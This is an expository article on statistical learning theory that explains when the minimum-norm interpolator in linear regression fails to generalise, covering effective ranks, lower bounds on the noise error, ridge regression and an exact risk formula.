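# When minimum-norm interpolation fails to generalise: lower bounds on excess risk and the role of sample size

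## Fitting noisy data exactly in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y, the label, as a weighted sum of p measurements collected in a vector x. The weights come from n training examples, each pairing an x with its y. Labels are usually noisy, meaning that part of y has nothing to do with x. With fewer weights than examples, no choice of weights matches every label, and least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. With more weights than examples, infinitely many choices match every training label exactly, including the noise. Statisticians say such a fit interpolates the data.

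Linear regression is about the simplest model in which an exact fit to noisy data can still predict reasonably well. The standard advice used to be to avoid such fits. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long et al., 2019) quotes a textbook that calls them unlikely to predict well, and contrasts this with experiments in which deep neural networks fitted noisy image labels perfectly and still made respectable predictions. Among the infinitely many exact linear fits, the usual choice is the one whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean norm. For some data it predicts almost as well as the best linear rule, but for other data its error provably stays above a positive constant. The outcome depends mostly on how the variance of the inputs is spread across directions.

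### The model and the estimator

Let X be the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs x_1, …, x_n, and let the vector y hold the n labels. The labels follow

y_j = x_jᵀθ* + ε_j,

where θ* is the parameter vector of the best linear rule and the noise terms ε_j are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The inputs are independent draws with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ]. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions in input space, and the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … are the variances of the inputs along those directions. The list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. (Much of the theory also allows p = ∞, so long as the eigenvalues have a finite sum.)

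The excess risk of a parameter vector θ is its expected squared error on a new example, minus that of θ*:

R(θ) = E[(y − xᵀθ)²] − E[(y − xᵀθ*)²] = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) = ∑_i λ_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here θ_i is the component of θ along the i-th eigenvector. The last form weights each squared error by the variance of the inputs along its direction, so an error along a direction in which inputs barely vary adds almost nothing to the total.

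Now for the estimator. Any parameter vector splits into a part in the span of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part changes no training prediction and only adds length, so the shortest exact fit has none of it. It therefore has the form Xᵀa for some vector a, and the requirement that it reproduce the labels fixes a. The result is the minimum-norm interpolator,

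θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

which exists whenever the n training inputs are linearly independent. Gradient descent on the squared training error, started from zero, reaches exactly this vector, because (as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show in a three-line proof) every step adds a combination of training inputs and so never leaves their span.

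### Signal error and noise error

Put y = Xθ* + ε into the formula for θ̂ and write P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X, which is the projection onto the span of the training inputs. Then

θ̂ − θ* = −(I − P)θ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The first term involves only the signal and the second only the noise. Insert both into the quadratic form for the excess risk and average over the noise. The cross term drops out because the noise has mean zero, which leaves

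E_ε R(θ̂) = θ*ᵀBθ* + σ² tr(C),

B = (I − P) Σ (I − P),

C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹ XΣXᵀ (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The signal error θ*ᵀBθ* is what would remain if the labels had no noise. The matrix I − P keeps the part of θ* perpendicular to every training input, about which the data contain no information, and Σ converts that missing part into prediction error. (Statisticians usually call this the bias, and the other term the variance.)

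The noise error is σ² tr(C). The j-th diagonal entry of C is the average squared error that one unit of noise on the j-th training label causes at a new input, and the trace sums these entries over the n labels. Bartlett and colleagues assume only that the noise variance is at least σ², so their noise error is at least σ² tr(C), which is enough for a lower bound.

Neither matrix depends on the labels, and C does not depend on θ* either. Since the signal error is never negative, a positive lower bound on tr(C) is a lower bound on the excess risk for every signal. Much of the work on failure therefore focuses on tr(C).

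### Where the noise goes

Any exact fit to noisy data must also fit the noise. If Xθ̂ = y = Xθ* + ε, then X(θ̂ − θ*) = ε, so the error vector θ̂ − θ* reproduces the noise at the training inputs. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) derives the interpolator with the smallest excess risk. Constructing it requires knowing θ*, so it is unavailable in practice, but its excess risk is a lower bound for every other interpolator. For Gaussian inputs, this bound is, with high probability, at least roughly σ²n/(√p + 2√n)². If p is a fixed multiple of n, that expression is constant, so collecting more data at the same ratio does not lower it. It tends to zero only if p grows faster than n.

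A large dimension can let the model fit noise with little harm to its predictions. Suppose the inputs have a few high-variance directions and a long tail of low-variance ones. Write S for the sum of the tail eigenvalues and t_j for the tail part of the training input x_j. If the tail is spread widely enough, each t_j has squared length about S, and the vectors t_1, …, t_n are nearly perpendicular to one another. Adding (ε_j/S)·t_j to the weights, where ε_j is the noise in label j, then raises the prediction at x_j by about ε_j and barely changes the predictions at the other training inputs, so the model fits the noise in that label.

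At a new input with tail part t, the same weights add an error of (ε_j/S)·tᵀt_j. The inner product tᵀt_j has mean zero and variance ∑λ_i², summed over the tail. The average squared error is therefore ε_j² ∑λ_i²/S², which equals ε_j²/m for a tail of m equal eigenvalues. Interpolating the noise in all n labels adds about σ²n/m to the risk. With 100 examples and 10,000 tail directions, this is about one per cent of σ².

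The size of the tail eigenvalues cancels in this calculation, even though noise is usually said to hide in low-variance directions. Low variance matters for the signal. The tail adds about S to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ and little elsewhere, as a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared norm of the weights) of strength S would. This shrinks the fitted weight along a high-variance direction i to roughly nλ_i/(nλ_i + S) of its true value. If S is small compared with nλ_i, the fit learns that direction almost completely. If S is large by comparison, the tail absorbs signal as well as noise.

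The survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), *Deep learning*, describes the fitted rule as the sum of a simple component that predicts and a spiky component that fits the noise and does little harm in favourable settings. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) use the same division in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, separating a small block of signal coordinates from a large block that fits the noise. They point out that this division exists only in the analysis, so the algorithm never has to find it.

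### Effective ranks and the split index

Two quantities from Bartlett and colleagues make "spread widely enough" precise. Drop the k largest eigenvalues and set

r_k = (∑_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1},  R_k = (∑_{i>k} λ_i)² / ∑_{i>k} λ_i².

Both r_k and R_k measure the effective number of directions that the remaining variance occupies. For m equal eigenvalues both equal m, and in general 1 ≤ r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². The excess risk from absorbing one unit of noise in the tail, computed above as ∑λ_i²/S², is 1/R_k. The size of r_k determines whether the tail can absorb the noise this way. When r_k is at least a large enough multiple of n, no tail direction dominates, and the tail parts of the n training inputs behave, up to constant factors, like perpendicular vectors of equal length.

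The split index is the first point at which that holds:

k* = min{k ≥ 0 : r_k ≥ bn}, with k* = ∞ if there is no such k.

The constant b > 1 depends only on how heavy the tails of the input distribution are. The first k* directions act like the variables of an ordinary small regression, and each adds about σ²/n to the noise error. The remaining directions absorb the rest of the noise. This is the intuition behind the main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which shows that the noise error is within constant factors of σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) if k* is a small enough fraction of n. Otherwise, the noise error is at least a constant times σ².

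Three small spectra illustrate the definitions. The examples use n = 100 and, only to simplify the arithmetic, b = 2, so the threshold bn is 200.

When all p eigenvalues are equal, r_k = R_k = p − k. If p = 1,000, then r_0 = 1,000 meets the threshold, so k* = 0 and n/R_0 = 0.1. If p = 150, then r_0 = 150 falls short, and removing directions only makes r_k smaller, so there is no split index even though the model has 1.5 times as many parameters as data points.

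People who call overfitting harmless usually have in mind a spectrum with a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Suppose five eigenvalues equal 1 and 10,000 equal 0.001. The small ones sum to 10, so r_0 = 15/1 = 15, and r_k falls by 1 at each step to r_4 = 11. After the fifth eigenvalue the denominator drops to 0.001 and r_5 jumps to 10,000. Hence k* = 5 and R_5 = 10,000, and the theorem's expression is 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06. The shrinkage formula gives 100/(100 + 10), so the fit keeps about 91 per cent of the signal along each large direction.

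*Geometric decay.* Let λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ for all i ≥ 1. The eigenvalues after the k-th sum to 2⁻ᵏ and the largest of them is half of that, so r_k = 2 for every k. Their squares sum to 4⁻ᵏ/3, so R_k = 3. However many leading directions are dropped, the effective rank of the rest is only 2 or 3, so k* = ∞ even though the dimension is infinite. With slower geometric decay, the same failure occurs at a larger n. If the ratio between successive eigenvalues is ρ, then r_k = 1/(1 − ρ) for all k. For ρ = 0.999 this is 1,000, and the split index is 0 at n = 100. Once n exceeds 500, the threshold 2n exceeds 1,000 and no split index exists. Increasing n alone therefore takes the problem out of the favourable case.

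### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Whether an interpolator generalises can depend on the sample size, so researchers classify interpolators by how their excess risk behaves as n grows. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) introduced the current names. Overfitting is *benign* if the excess risk goes to zero, *tempered* if it goes to a positive finite constant, and *catastrophic* if it goes to infinity. For example, predicting from the single nearest training example is tempered, because its risk converges to a value worse than the best possible. A positive constant lower bound on the excess risk rules out benign overfitting but leaves the other two cases possible.

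The names apply to a sequence of problems, one for each n, and authors differ on what else may change with n. Mallinar and colleagues hold the task and its dimension fixed, arguing that data accumulate this way in practice. Bartlett and colleagues also let the covariance and the dimension change with n, which makes benign cases much easier to find.

"Benign" is also used for the noise error alone. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, sort problems by a noise fraction v between 0 and 1 that determines the noise error. They call the case v → 0 "variance-benign" and treat v → 1 as catastrophic. A variance-benign problem can still have a large signal error.

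### The simplest failure: p = n with equal variances

Take as many parameters as data points, p = n, and Σ = I. For Gaussian inputs X is then a square invertible matrix, P is the identity, and B = 0. Without noise θ̂ would equal θ* exactly, so the whole excess risk is noise error. The other matrix simplifies too:

C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ = (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The trace of C is the sum of 1/μ_i over the n eigenvalues μ_i of XXᵀ. These eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squares of all n² entries of X, which is close to n², so their average is about n. The sum of the reciprocals of n positive numbers with average n is at least n·(1/n) = 1. So tr(C) is at least about 1, and the noise error is at least about σ², no matter how large n is. On a new example, the interpolator therefore has at least about twice the squared error of the best linear rule.

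Bartlett and colleagues use the same example and argue that all the eigenvalues of XXᵀ lie within a constant factor of n. At p = n, only the upper bound on the eigenvalues holds, because the smallest eigenvalue is typically of order 1/n. The lower bound on the error is still valid, but the actual error is far larger.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, computed the exact expected error for Gaussian inputs with Σ = I. The expected noise error is infinite at p = n and p = n + 1, and equals σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2. With n = 100, that is 100σ² at p = 102, about σ² at p = 200 and 0.11σ² at p = 1,000. The expected signal error is ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p), which rises with p as the noise error falls, reaching 0.9‖θ*‖² at p = 1,000.

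## The lower bound on the error caused by noise

When p = n and all variances are equal, the noise error is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, and a simple average bounds it from below. For a general spectrum, XΣXᵀ and XXᵀ are different matrices and do not cancel, so a lower bound on tr(C) has to add up the contributions from each direction. Bartlett and colleagues derive such a bound for every covariance matrix and every sample size.

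### The theorem and its assumptions

The bound depends on the split index k*, the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn. For constants c and c_1 greater than 1,

E R(θ̂) ≥ σ²/c  if k* ≥ n/c_1,

E R(θ̂) ≥ (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*})  if k* < n/c_1.

The constant floor σ²/c also covers spectra with no split index, k* = ∞. When k* < n/c_1 there is a matching upper bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise adds at most c·log(1/δ)·σ_y²·(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the excess risk, for any δ with log(1/δ) < n/c. (A separate term covers the signal.)

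The assumptions are these:

- **Independence.** In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, the i-th component of x is √λ_i times a variable with mean zero and variance one, and these variables are independent of one another.
- **Light tails.** Each of these variables is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_x². That is, E exp(uz) ≤ exp(σ_x²u²/2) for every u, so large values are about as rare as for a Gaussian variable of variance σ_x².
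- **Noise.** Given x, the noise has mean zero and variance at least σ², and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_y².
- **Non-degeneracy.** If one deletes any single eigenvector direction, the n training inputs remain linearly independent.

Jointly Gaussian data whose covariance has more than n non-zero eigenvalues meet all four assumptions. The last assumption rules out p = n, because deleting a direction would leave n vectors in n − 1 dimensions. The noise assumption requires the average label at x to equal xᵀθ*, so the theorem does not cover data that a linear rule only approximates.

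The lower bound contains σ² and the upper bound contains σ_y². For Gaussian noise of constant variance, σ² and σ_y² are equal. If some inputs have much noisier labels than others, σ² is the variance at the inputs with the least label noise, and the two bounds can be far apart even though their spectral terms agree.

The constants b, c and c_1 depend only on σ_x, but the proof does not compute them. The result therefore shows how the lower bound changes with n, p and the spectrum, but not its numerical value. The sample size at which the bound starts to apply is also unspecified, because the key step holds with probability 1 − 10e^(−n/c), which is positive only when n exceeds about 2.3c.

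### What k*/n and n/R_{k*} measure

The term k*/n is the error from estimating the leading k* coefficients as in ordinary regression, and n/R_{k*} is the error from fitting the rest of the noise with the tail directions.

Neither term can be large. The first is below 1/c_1 by assumption, and the second is at most 1/b because R_{k*} ≥ r_{k*} ≥ bn. But if either term stays bounded away from zero as n grows, the interpolator fails to generalise even though a split index exists. Suppose c_1 < 10, n/10 directions have large variance, and the tail is extremely wide. Then k*/n = 0.1 at every sample size, so more data do not help as long as the number of large-variance directions grows in proportion to n.

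Alternatively, if there are p = 10n equal eigenvalues and b is at most 10, the split index is 0 and n/R_0 = 0.1, so the bound is 0.1σ²/c for every n. The exact formula of Belkin and colleagues for Gaussian inputs, σ²n/(p − n − 1), gives about 0.11σ². The bound therefore has the right order here and is too small by a factor of about c, whose value is unknown.

### One direction at a time

The proof begins by writing tr(C) as a sum over eigenvector directions. Let z_i be the vector in ℝⁿ that holds the i-th component of each training input, divided by √λ_i. Its n entries are independent with variance one, and by the independence assumption z_1, z_2, … are independent vectors. In this notation

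A = XXᵀ = ∑_i λ_i z_i z_iᵀ,  XΣXᵀ = ∑_i λ_i² z_i z_iᵀ,

and therefore

tr(C) = ∑_i λ_i² z_iᵀA⁻²z_i.

Each term is the contribution of one direction to the excess risk. Fitting the noise ε gives direction i the weight √λ_i z_iᵀA⁻¹ε. If the noise has variance one, the expected square of this weight is λ_i z_iᵀA⁻²z_i. Multiplying by λ_i gives the direction's contribution, λ_i² z_iᵀA⁻²z_i.

The difficulty is that A itself contains z_i. The Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula, which describes how an inverse changes when one adds a low-rank matrix, separates the two. Write A_{−i} for A without the term λ_i z_i z_iᵀ. The formula gives

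A⁻¹z_i = A_{−i}⁻¹z_i / (1 + λ_i a_i),  where a_i = z_iᵀA_{−i}⁻¹z_i.

With d_i for the squared length of A_{−i}⁻¹z_i, the contribution of direction i becomes

λ_i² z_iᵀA⁻²z_i = λ_i² d_i / (1 + λ_i a_i)² = (d_i/a_i²)·(1 + 1/(λ_i a_i))⁻².

Now z_i appears only alongside A_{−i}, which contains the other directions and is independent of z_i.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a_i² ≤ ‖z_i‖² d_i, so the factor d_i/a_i² is at least 1/‖z_i‖². Since z_i has n entries of variance one, ‖z_i‖² is at most a constant times n, and the factor is therefore at least a constant times 1/n, except with probability exponentially small in n.

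The other factor needs a lower bound on a_i, so we need to show that A_{−i} is not too large in most directions of ℝⁿ. Choose any k and let S_k = ∑_{j>k} λ_j, so that r_k = S_k/λ_{k+1}. The first k eigenvector directions contribute a matrix of rank at most k to A_{−i}, so at least n − k eigenvalues of A_{−i} are no larger than the top eigenvalue of the tail matrix A_k = ∑_{j>k} λ_j z_j z_jᵀ.

To bound that top eigenvalue, we first fix a unit vector u. Then uᵀA_k u is a weighted sum of independent variables, and Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability that it is far from its mean, S_k. Applying this at each point of a grid of at most 9ⁿ points extends the bound to the whole sphere, so with high probability the top eigenvalue is below a constant times S_k + nλ_{k+1}.

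Because z_i is independent of A_{−i}, it has no tendency to line up with the k large eigenvalues. If k is at most a small fraction of n, the part of z_i in the remaining n − k dimensions has squared length at least a constant times n. Hence a_i is at least a constant times n/(S_k + nλ_{k+1}). Altogether, for every direction i and every k ≤ n/c, with probability at least 1 − 5e^(−n/c),

λ_i² z_iᵀA⁻²z_i ≥ (1/(cn))·(1 + (S_k + nλ_{k+1})/(nλ_i))⁻².

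(Here and below c stands for a constant that may differ from line to line.)

This inequality holds without any condition on r_k, because the proof needs only an upper bound on the eigenvalues of the tail matrix, and that bound holds for every spectrum. The lower bound on the noise error therefore applies whether interpolation generalises well or badly.

For the earlier spectrum, with five eigenvalues equal to 1 and 10,000 equal to 0.001, setting n = 100 and k = 5 gives S_5 + nλ_6 = 10 + 0.1 = 10.1. Without the factor 1/c, each large direction contributes (1/100)(1 + 10.1/100)⁻², or about 0.0082, and each small one contributes (1/100)(1 + 10.1/0.1)⁻², or about 0.00000096. The five large directions add up to 0.041 and the 10,000 small ones to 0.0096. The total of 0.051 is close to the theorem's 0.05 + 0.01.

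### Adding up the directions

Each single-direction bound can fail with probability 5e^(−n/c). Adding up these probabilities, the usual way to make many bounds hold at once, gives an infinite sum when there are infinitely many directions. Bartlett and colleagues instead use a short argument that does not require the terms to be independent.

Suppose non-negative random variables η_i each exceed a number t_i with probability at least 1 − δ. Then ∑η_i is at least ½∑t_i with probability at least 1 − 2δ. To prove this, let E be the event that ∑η_i < ½∑t_i, and let q be its probability. For each i, E and η_i > t_i occur together with probability at least q − δ, so the expectation of η_i·1_E is at least t_i(q − δ). Summing over i shows that the expectation of 1_E·∑η_i is at least (q − δ)∑t_i. It is also at most (q/2)∑t_i, because ∑η_i < ½∑t_i on E. Hence q − δ ≤ q/2, so q ≤ 2δ.

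So the total is at least half of what the individual bounds promise, and the failure probability only doubles, however many directions there are. This works because a sum can be large even if a few of its terms are small. Applied to tr(C), it gives, for any k ≤ n/c and with probability at least 1 − 10e^(−n/c),

tr(C) ≥ (1/(cn)) ∑_i min{1, (n/r_k)²(λ_i/λ_{k+1})², (λ_i/λ_{k+1})²}.

The minimum comes from replacing the sum of three terms inside the brackets by its largest term, which weakens the bound by at most a factor of 9.

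Suppose r_k < bn. Then n/r_k is more than 1/b. The first k + 1 directions all have λ_i ≥ λ_{k+1}, so each adds at least 1/b² to the sum, and

tr(C) ≥ (k + 1)/(cb²n).

If r_k stays below bn for every k up to n/c, we can choose the largest such k. The right-hand side is then a positive constant independent of n, which proves the lower bound σ²/c.

The geometric spectrum λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ is an example. With n = 100, S_k + nλ_{k+1} equals 51·2⁻ᵏ, and the single-direction bounds add up to about (k − 1)/(cn). Raising k by one therefore raises the bound by about 1/(cn), and this continues until k reaches a fixed fraction of n. At every scale there are too few lower-variance directions to absorb the noise, so the interpolator incurs the full estimation error for a number of coefficients proportional to n.

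### Why the split falls at k*

Suppose instead that r_k ≥ bn for some k ≤ n/c. Then n/r_k is below 1, and the last entry of the minimum is redundant. What remains is

tr(C) ≥ (1/c) ∑_i min{1/n, nλ_i²/S_k²}.

A direction costs 1/n if the interpolator estimates its coefficient from the data, and nλ_i²/S_k² if the direction merely helps to absorb noise. The lower bound charges whichever is less. The two are equal at λ_i = S_k/n, and since the eigenvalues decrease, the directions that pay 1/n form an initial block. The sum is therefore the smallest value, over all block lengths l ≤ k, of

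l/n + n∑_{i>l} λ_i²/S_k².

For k = k*, the best block length is k*, up to constants. By definition, r_{k*−1} = 1 + S_{k*}/λ_{k*} < bn, so λ_{k*} > S_{k*}/(bn). Because r_{k*} ≥ bn, we also have λ_{k*+1} ≤ S_{k*}/(bn). The threshold S_{k*}/(bn) therefore separates the first k* eigenvalues from the rest. Shifting the threshold from S_{k*}/n to S_{k*}/(bn) changes the bound by a factor of at most b². This gives k*/n + n∑_{i>k*} λ_i²/S_{k*}², where the second term equals n/R_{k*} by the definition of R_k.

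Bartlett and colleagues point out that the choice of k makes little difference to the bound. For every k ≤ n/c with r_k ≥ bn, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ lies within a constant factor of S_k. All such k therefore have nearly the same S_k, and so give nearly the same bound.

The matching upper bound uses the same decomposition. For the first k* directions, d_i/a_i² must be at most a constant times 1/n, and for the others, z_iᵀA⁻²z_i must be at most a constant times n/S_{k*}². Both bounds require the smallest eigenvalue of the tail matrix to be at least a constant times S_{k*}. The grid argument proves this only when r_{k*} ≥ bn. If there is no split index, the lower bound on tr(C) still holds, but the upper bound does not.

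### Tempered and catastrophic failure get the same floor

The theorem gives the same lower bound, σ²/c, whether the failure is tempered or catastrophic. Suppose the eigenvalues are equal, the inputs are Gaussian and, for illustration, b = 2. If p = 1.5n, the noise error is about 2σ² for large n, which is tempered. If p = n + 2, it is nσ², which is catastrophic. Neither spectrum has a split index, so the bound applies to both.

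The difference comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. The inequality d_i/a_i² ≥ 1/‖z_i‖² is close to an equality only if A_{−i}⁻¹z_i points in nearly the same direction as z_i, as it does when the eigenvalues of A_{−i} are all comparable. If A_{−i} has a tiny eigenvalue, its inverse greatly stretches the component of z_i along the corresponding eigenvector, and d_i/a_i² is far greater than 1/n. At p = n + 1 with equal variances, A_{−i} is a square Gaussian matrix times its transpose, and its smallest eigenvalue is typically of order 1/n. Then d_i/a_i² is typically of order 1, about n times the lower bound 1/‖z_i‖² used in the proof.

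Upper bounds on the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are enough to prove that interpolation fails, but not to determine how much error an eigenvalue close to zero causes. A more precise estimate of the error requires knowing the small eigenvalues.

The bound also applies only to the excess risk averaged over the noise in the labels. It holds for nearly every draw of the training inputs, since the bound on tr(C) holds with probability 1 − 10e^(−n/c), but the theorem does not limit the chance that a particular set of labels gives an excess risk below the bound.

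### Adding a ridge penalty

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, extend the analysis to the estimator Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y, where τ ≥ 0 is the strength of a ridge penalty. At τ = 0 this is the minimum-norm interpolator. The penalty joins the tail sum in a modified effective rank,

ρ_k = (τ + S_k)/(nλ_{k+1}),

which at τ = 0 is r_k/n. For inputs with independent components and noise of variance σ², their lower bound on the noise error is

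(σ²/(cn)) ∑_i min{1, λ_i²/(σ_x⁴ λ_{k+1}²(ρ_k + 2)²)}.

This is the earlier sum over directions in a more usable form. The constant c is now universal, and the dependence on the tails of the inputs appears explicitly as σ_x⁴ (under a slightly different definition of σ_x). The range of k is also more explicit, extending almost to n/2 for large n. For the geometric spectrum with τ = 0, we have r_k = 2 and ρ_k = 2/n, which is negligible for large n. All but a few of the first k directions then each add a full 1 to the sum, so with k near n/2 the lower bound is about σ²/(2c) for large n.

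They also compare the sum with the expression in their upper bound, k/n + n∑_{i>k} λ_i²/(τ + S_k)². If k is the first index at which ρ_k exceeds a threshold β, the two expressions differ by at most a factor of max{(2 + β)², (1 + 2/β)²}. This factor is 9 at β = 1, so the spectral parts of the two bounds agree within a factor of 9 when the threshold is r_k > n. The full bounds also include constants that depend on the inputs.

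A larger penalty τ increases ρ_k and so lowers the noise bound. The effect can be large for spectra without a split index. With λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ, n = 100, k = 10 and τ = nλ_{11} ≈ 0.049, the upper-bound expression is 0.10 + 0.013 = 0.113, and with a suitable penalty it tends to zero as n grows. This τ is about a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is about nλ_1 = 50. A very small departure from exact interpolation therefore removes the constant lower bound on the noise error, although a penalty also shrinks the signal.

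Tsigler and Bartlett do not expect their upper bound to be sharp when the eigenvalues decay quickly and τ is zero. That is when interpolation fails, so the ridge analysis does not distinguish tempered from catastrophic failure either.

### A geometric proof

For Gaussian inputs, Lecué and Shang (2023), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, reach the same noise terms without first splitting the error into signal and noise parts. They split the estimator. Let X_h and X_t be the parts of X in the first k eigenvector directions and in the rest. The minimum-norm interpolator is the sum of a head β̂_h and a tail β̂_t. For any choice of the head β, the shortest tail that completes the fit is X_tᵀ(X_tX_tᵀ)⁻¹(y − X_hβ). The head therefore minimises

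‖X_tᵀ(X_tX_tᵀ)⁻¹(y − X_hβ)‖² + ‖β‖².

If X_tX_tᵀ is close to S_k times the identity, the first norm is close to ‖y − X_hβ‖²/S_k. The head is then approximately a ridge estimator with penalty S_k, and the tail interpolates the residual.

The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem from convex geometry to show that X_tX_tᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity. By this theorem, a random low-dimensional slice through the centre of a high-dimensional convex body is nearly a ball. The body here is an ellipsoid whose axes depend on the tail eigenvalues. The largest dimension in which its slices are nearly round is a known geometric quantity, and it lies between r_k/4 and r_k, up to a constant factor, where r_k is the effective rank. With n examples, the proof needs a nearly round slice of dimension n, so r_k must exceed a constant times n.

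Their lower bound states that if n is large enough and k* < n/4, for a constant b of at least 24, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times the largest of σ²k*/n, σ²n/R_{k*} and two terms that depend on the signal. The bound holds for every θ*. This was already true of the noise terms, so the main gain is in the signal terms, for which Tsigler and Bartlett had averaged over random signs of the coefficients. The proof also does not need Tsigler and Bartlett's assumption about the smallest eigenvalues of XXᵀ with one direction removed. But the bound requires a split index, so it does not replace the constant lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues for spectra without one.

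In the geometric approach, Lecué and Shang's upper bound holds for many ways of dividing the directions into a head and a tail, including heads with more than n directions and heads that skip some of the largest eigenvalues. The lower bound matches the upper bound when the head is the first k* directions, so no other division can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

They also point out a limit on the error any estimator can guarantee with high probability. Under Gaussian noise, whatever the spectrum, an estimator that guarantees excess risk at most e with probability 1 − δ for every linear signal must have e ≥ cσ²log(1/δ)/n. For a failure probability of e^(−n), the guaranteed bound is therefore at least a constant times σ². Their own upper bound fails with probability about e^(−k*), up to constants, which is compatible with this limit.

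### What becomes of the independence assumption

The later results relax the assumptions unevenly. The table lists what each noise bound requires of the inputs.

| Noise bound | Components of x | Tails of x | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, lower | independent | sub-Gaussian | non-degeneracy |
| Bartlett and colleagues, upper | independent | sub-Gaussian | k* < n/c_1 |
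| Tsigler and Bartlett, lower | independent | sub-Gaussian | none on the spectrum |
| Tsigler and Bartlett, upper | may be dependent | sub-Gaussian | well-conditioned tail matrix |
| Lecué and Shang, lower | Gaussian, hence independent | Gaussian | k* < n/4 |
| Lecué and Shang, heavy-tailed upper | independent and symmetric | about log n moments | k* a small fraction of n |

The original proof uses independence in two places. It makes z_i independent of A_{−i}, so z_i cannot lie mostly in the span of the eigenvectors of A_{−i} with the few large eigenvalues, and it makes the eigenvalues of the tail matrix concentrate. For their upper bound, Tsigler and Bartlett instead assume that the tail matrix plus τI is well conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is at most a constant multiple of its smallest. They then prove that ρ_k is at least a constant under this assumption. At τ = 0, the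 tail matrix can therefore be well conditioned only if r_k is at least a constant times n, so the effective-rank condition is not an artefact of assuming independence.

They also give a sufficient condition for τ = 0, which requires that r_k be large compared with n and that the tail part of an input rarely be much shorter than its typical length. The length matters because the diagonal entries of the tail matrix are the squared lengths of the tail parts, and fitting the noise in an example's label takes very large weights if its tail part is very short. Independent components rule this out automatically, because the squared length is then a sum of many independent terms. If the components are dependent, they may all be small at once, and that case must be excluded separately. The condition holds, for instance, in many regressions with polynomial kernels on bounded data.

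Lecué and Shang weaken the concentration assumption instead. Their heavy-tailed theorem requires control only of the inputs' moments up to order about log n, and slightly more than four moments of the noise. The error rate is the same as for Gaussian data, but the bound can fail with probability of order 1/k*, compared with e^(−k*) in the Gaussian case, up to constants. This is also an upper bound, so it extends the known cases of benign overfitting but not those of failure.

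All three lower bounds still assume independent components, which excludes much of kernel regression, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge. Let the input be an angle x, uniform on the circle, and let the features be cos x, cos 2x, cos 3x and so on. These are uncorrelated, so Σ is diagonal, but the first feature determines all the others (for example, cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1). Then z_i and A_{−i} are functions of the same n angles, so the step that prevents z_i from lining up with the eigenvectors of A_{−i} that have large eigenvalues no longer applies. Proving that interpolation fails on such features requires a different argument.

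## An exact risk formula and what it says about failure

The lower bounds on the noise error contain a constant of unknown size, and they give the same floor whether the failure is mild or unbounded. A closed-form approximation to the excess risk, in terms of the eigenvalues, the signal and σ², avoids both problems. If the inputs behave enough like Gaussian vectors, its relative error tends to zero as n grows, so it gives the size of the excess risk as well as its order.

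### The formula

Let κ be the positive solution of

∑_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n.

As κ rises from zero, the left-hand side falls steadily from p towards zero, so there is exactly one solution whenever more than n eigenvalues are positive. On average, the interpolator recovers about a fraction s_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of the true coefficient in direction i. This fraction is close to one if λ_i is far above κ and close to zero if λ_i is far below it. The fractions add up to n, so n examples can recover n coefficients completely or a larger number partially.

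The number κ is the implicit regularisation. Setting κ = S/n in s_i, where S is the sum of the tail eigenvalues, gives the earlier shrinkage factor nλ_i/(nλ_i + S).

Next, define

v = (1/n) ∑_i s_i²,  b = ∑_i λ_i θ*_i² (1 − s_i)².

The noise fraction v lies strictly between 0 and 1, because each s_i² is smaller than s_i. The other sum, b, is the unlearned signal. (The same letter stood for the constant in the split-index condition r_k ≥ bn. In this section it means only the unlearned signal.) The formula is

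R(θ̂) ≈ (σ²v + b)/(1 − v).

The noise error is thus σ²v/(1 − v) and the signal error is b/(1 − v). If σ² > 0 and v stays above a positive constant as n grows, the excess risk also stays above a positive constant. If σ² > 0 and v tends to 1, the noise error grows without limit.

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, explain the shape of the formula with a simpler problem that has the same risk. In that problem, each direction i supplies a single measurement of √λ_i θ*_i, with independent Gaussian noise of variance (σ² + R)/n, where R is the excess risk itself. Ridge regression with penalty κ on these measurements makes an error b through shrinkage and an error (σ² + R)v through noise. The total has to equal R, so

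R = b + (σ² + R)v,

and solving for R gives the formula. Loosely speaking, the errors in all the other directions act on each direction like extra label noise, and the factor 1/(1 − v) accounts for this feedback.

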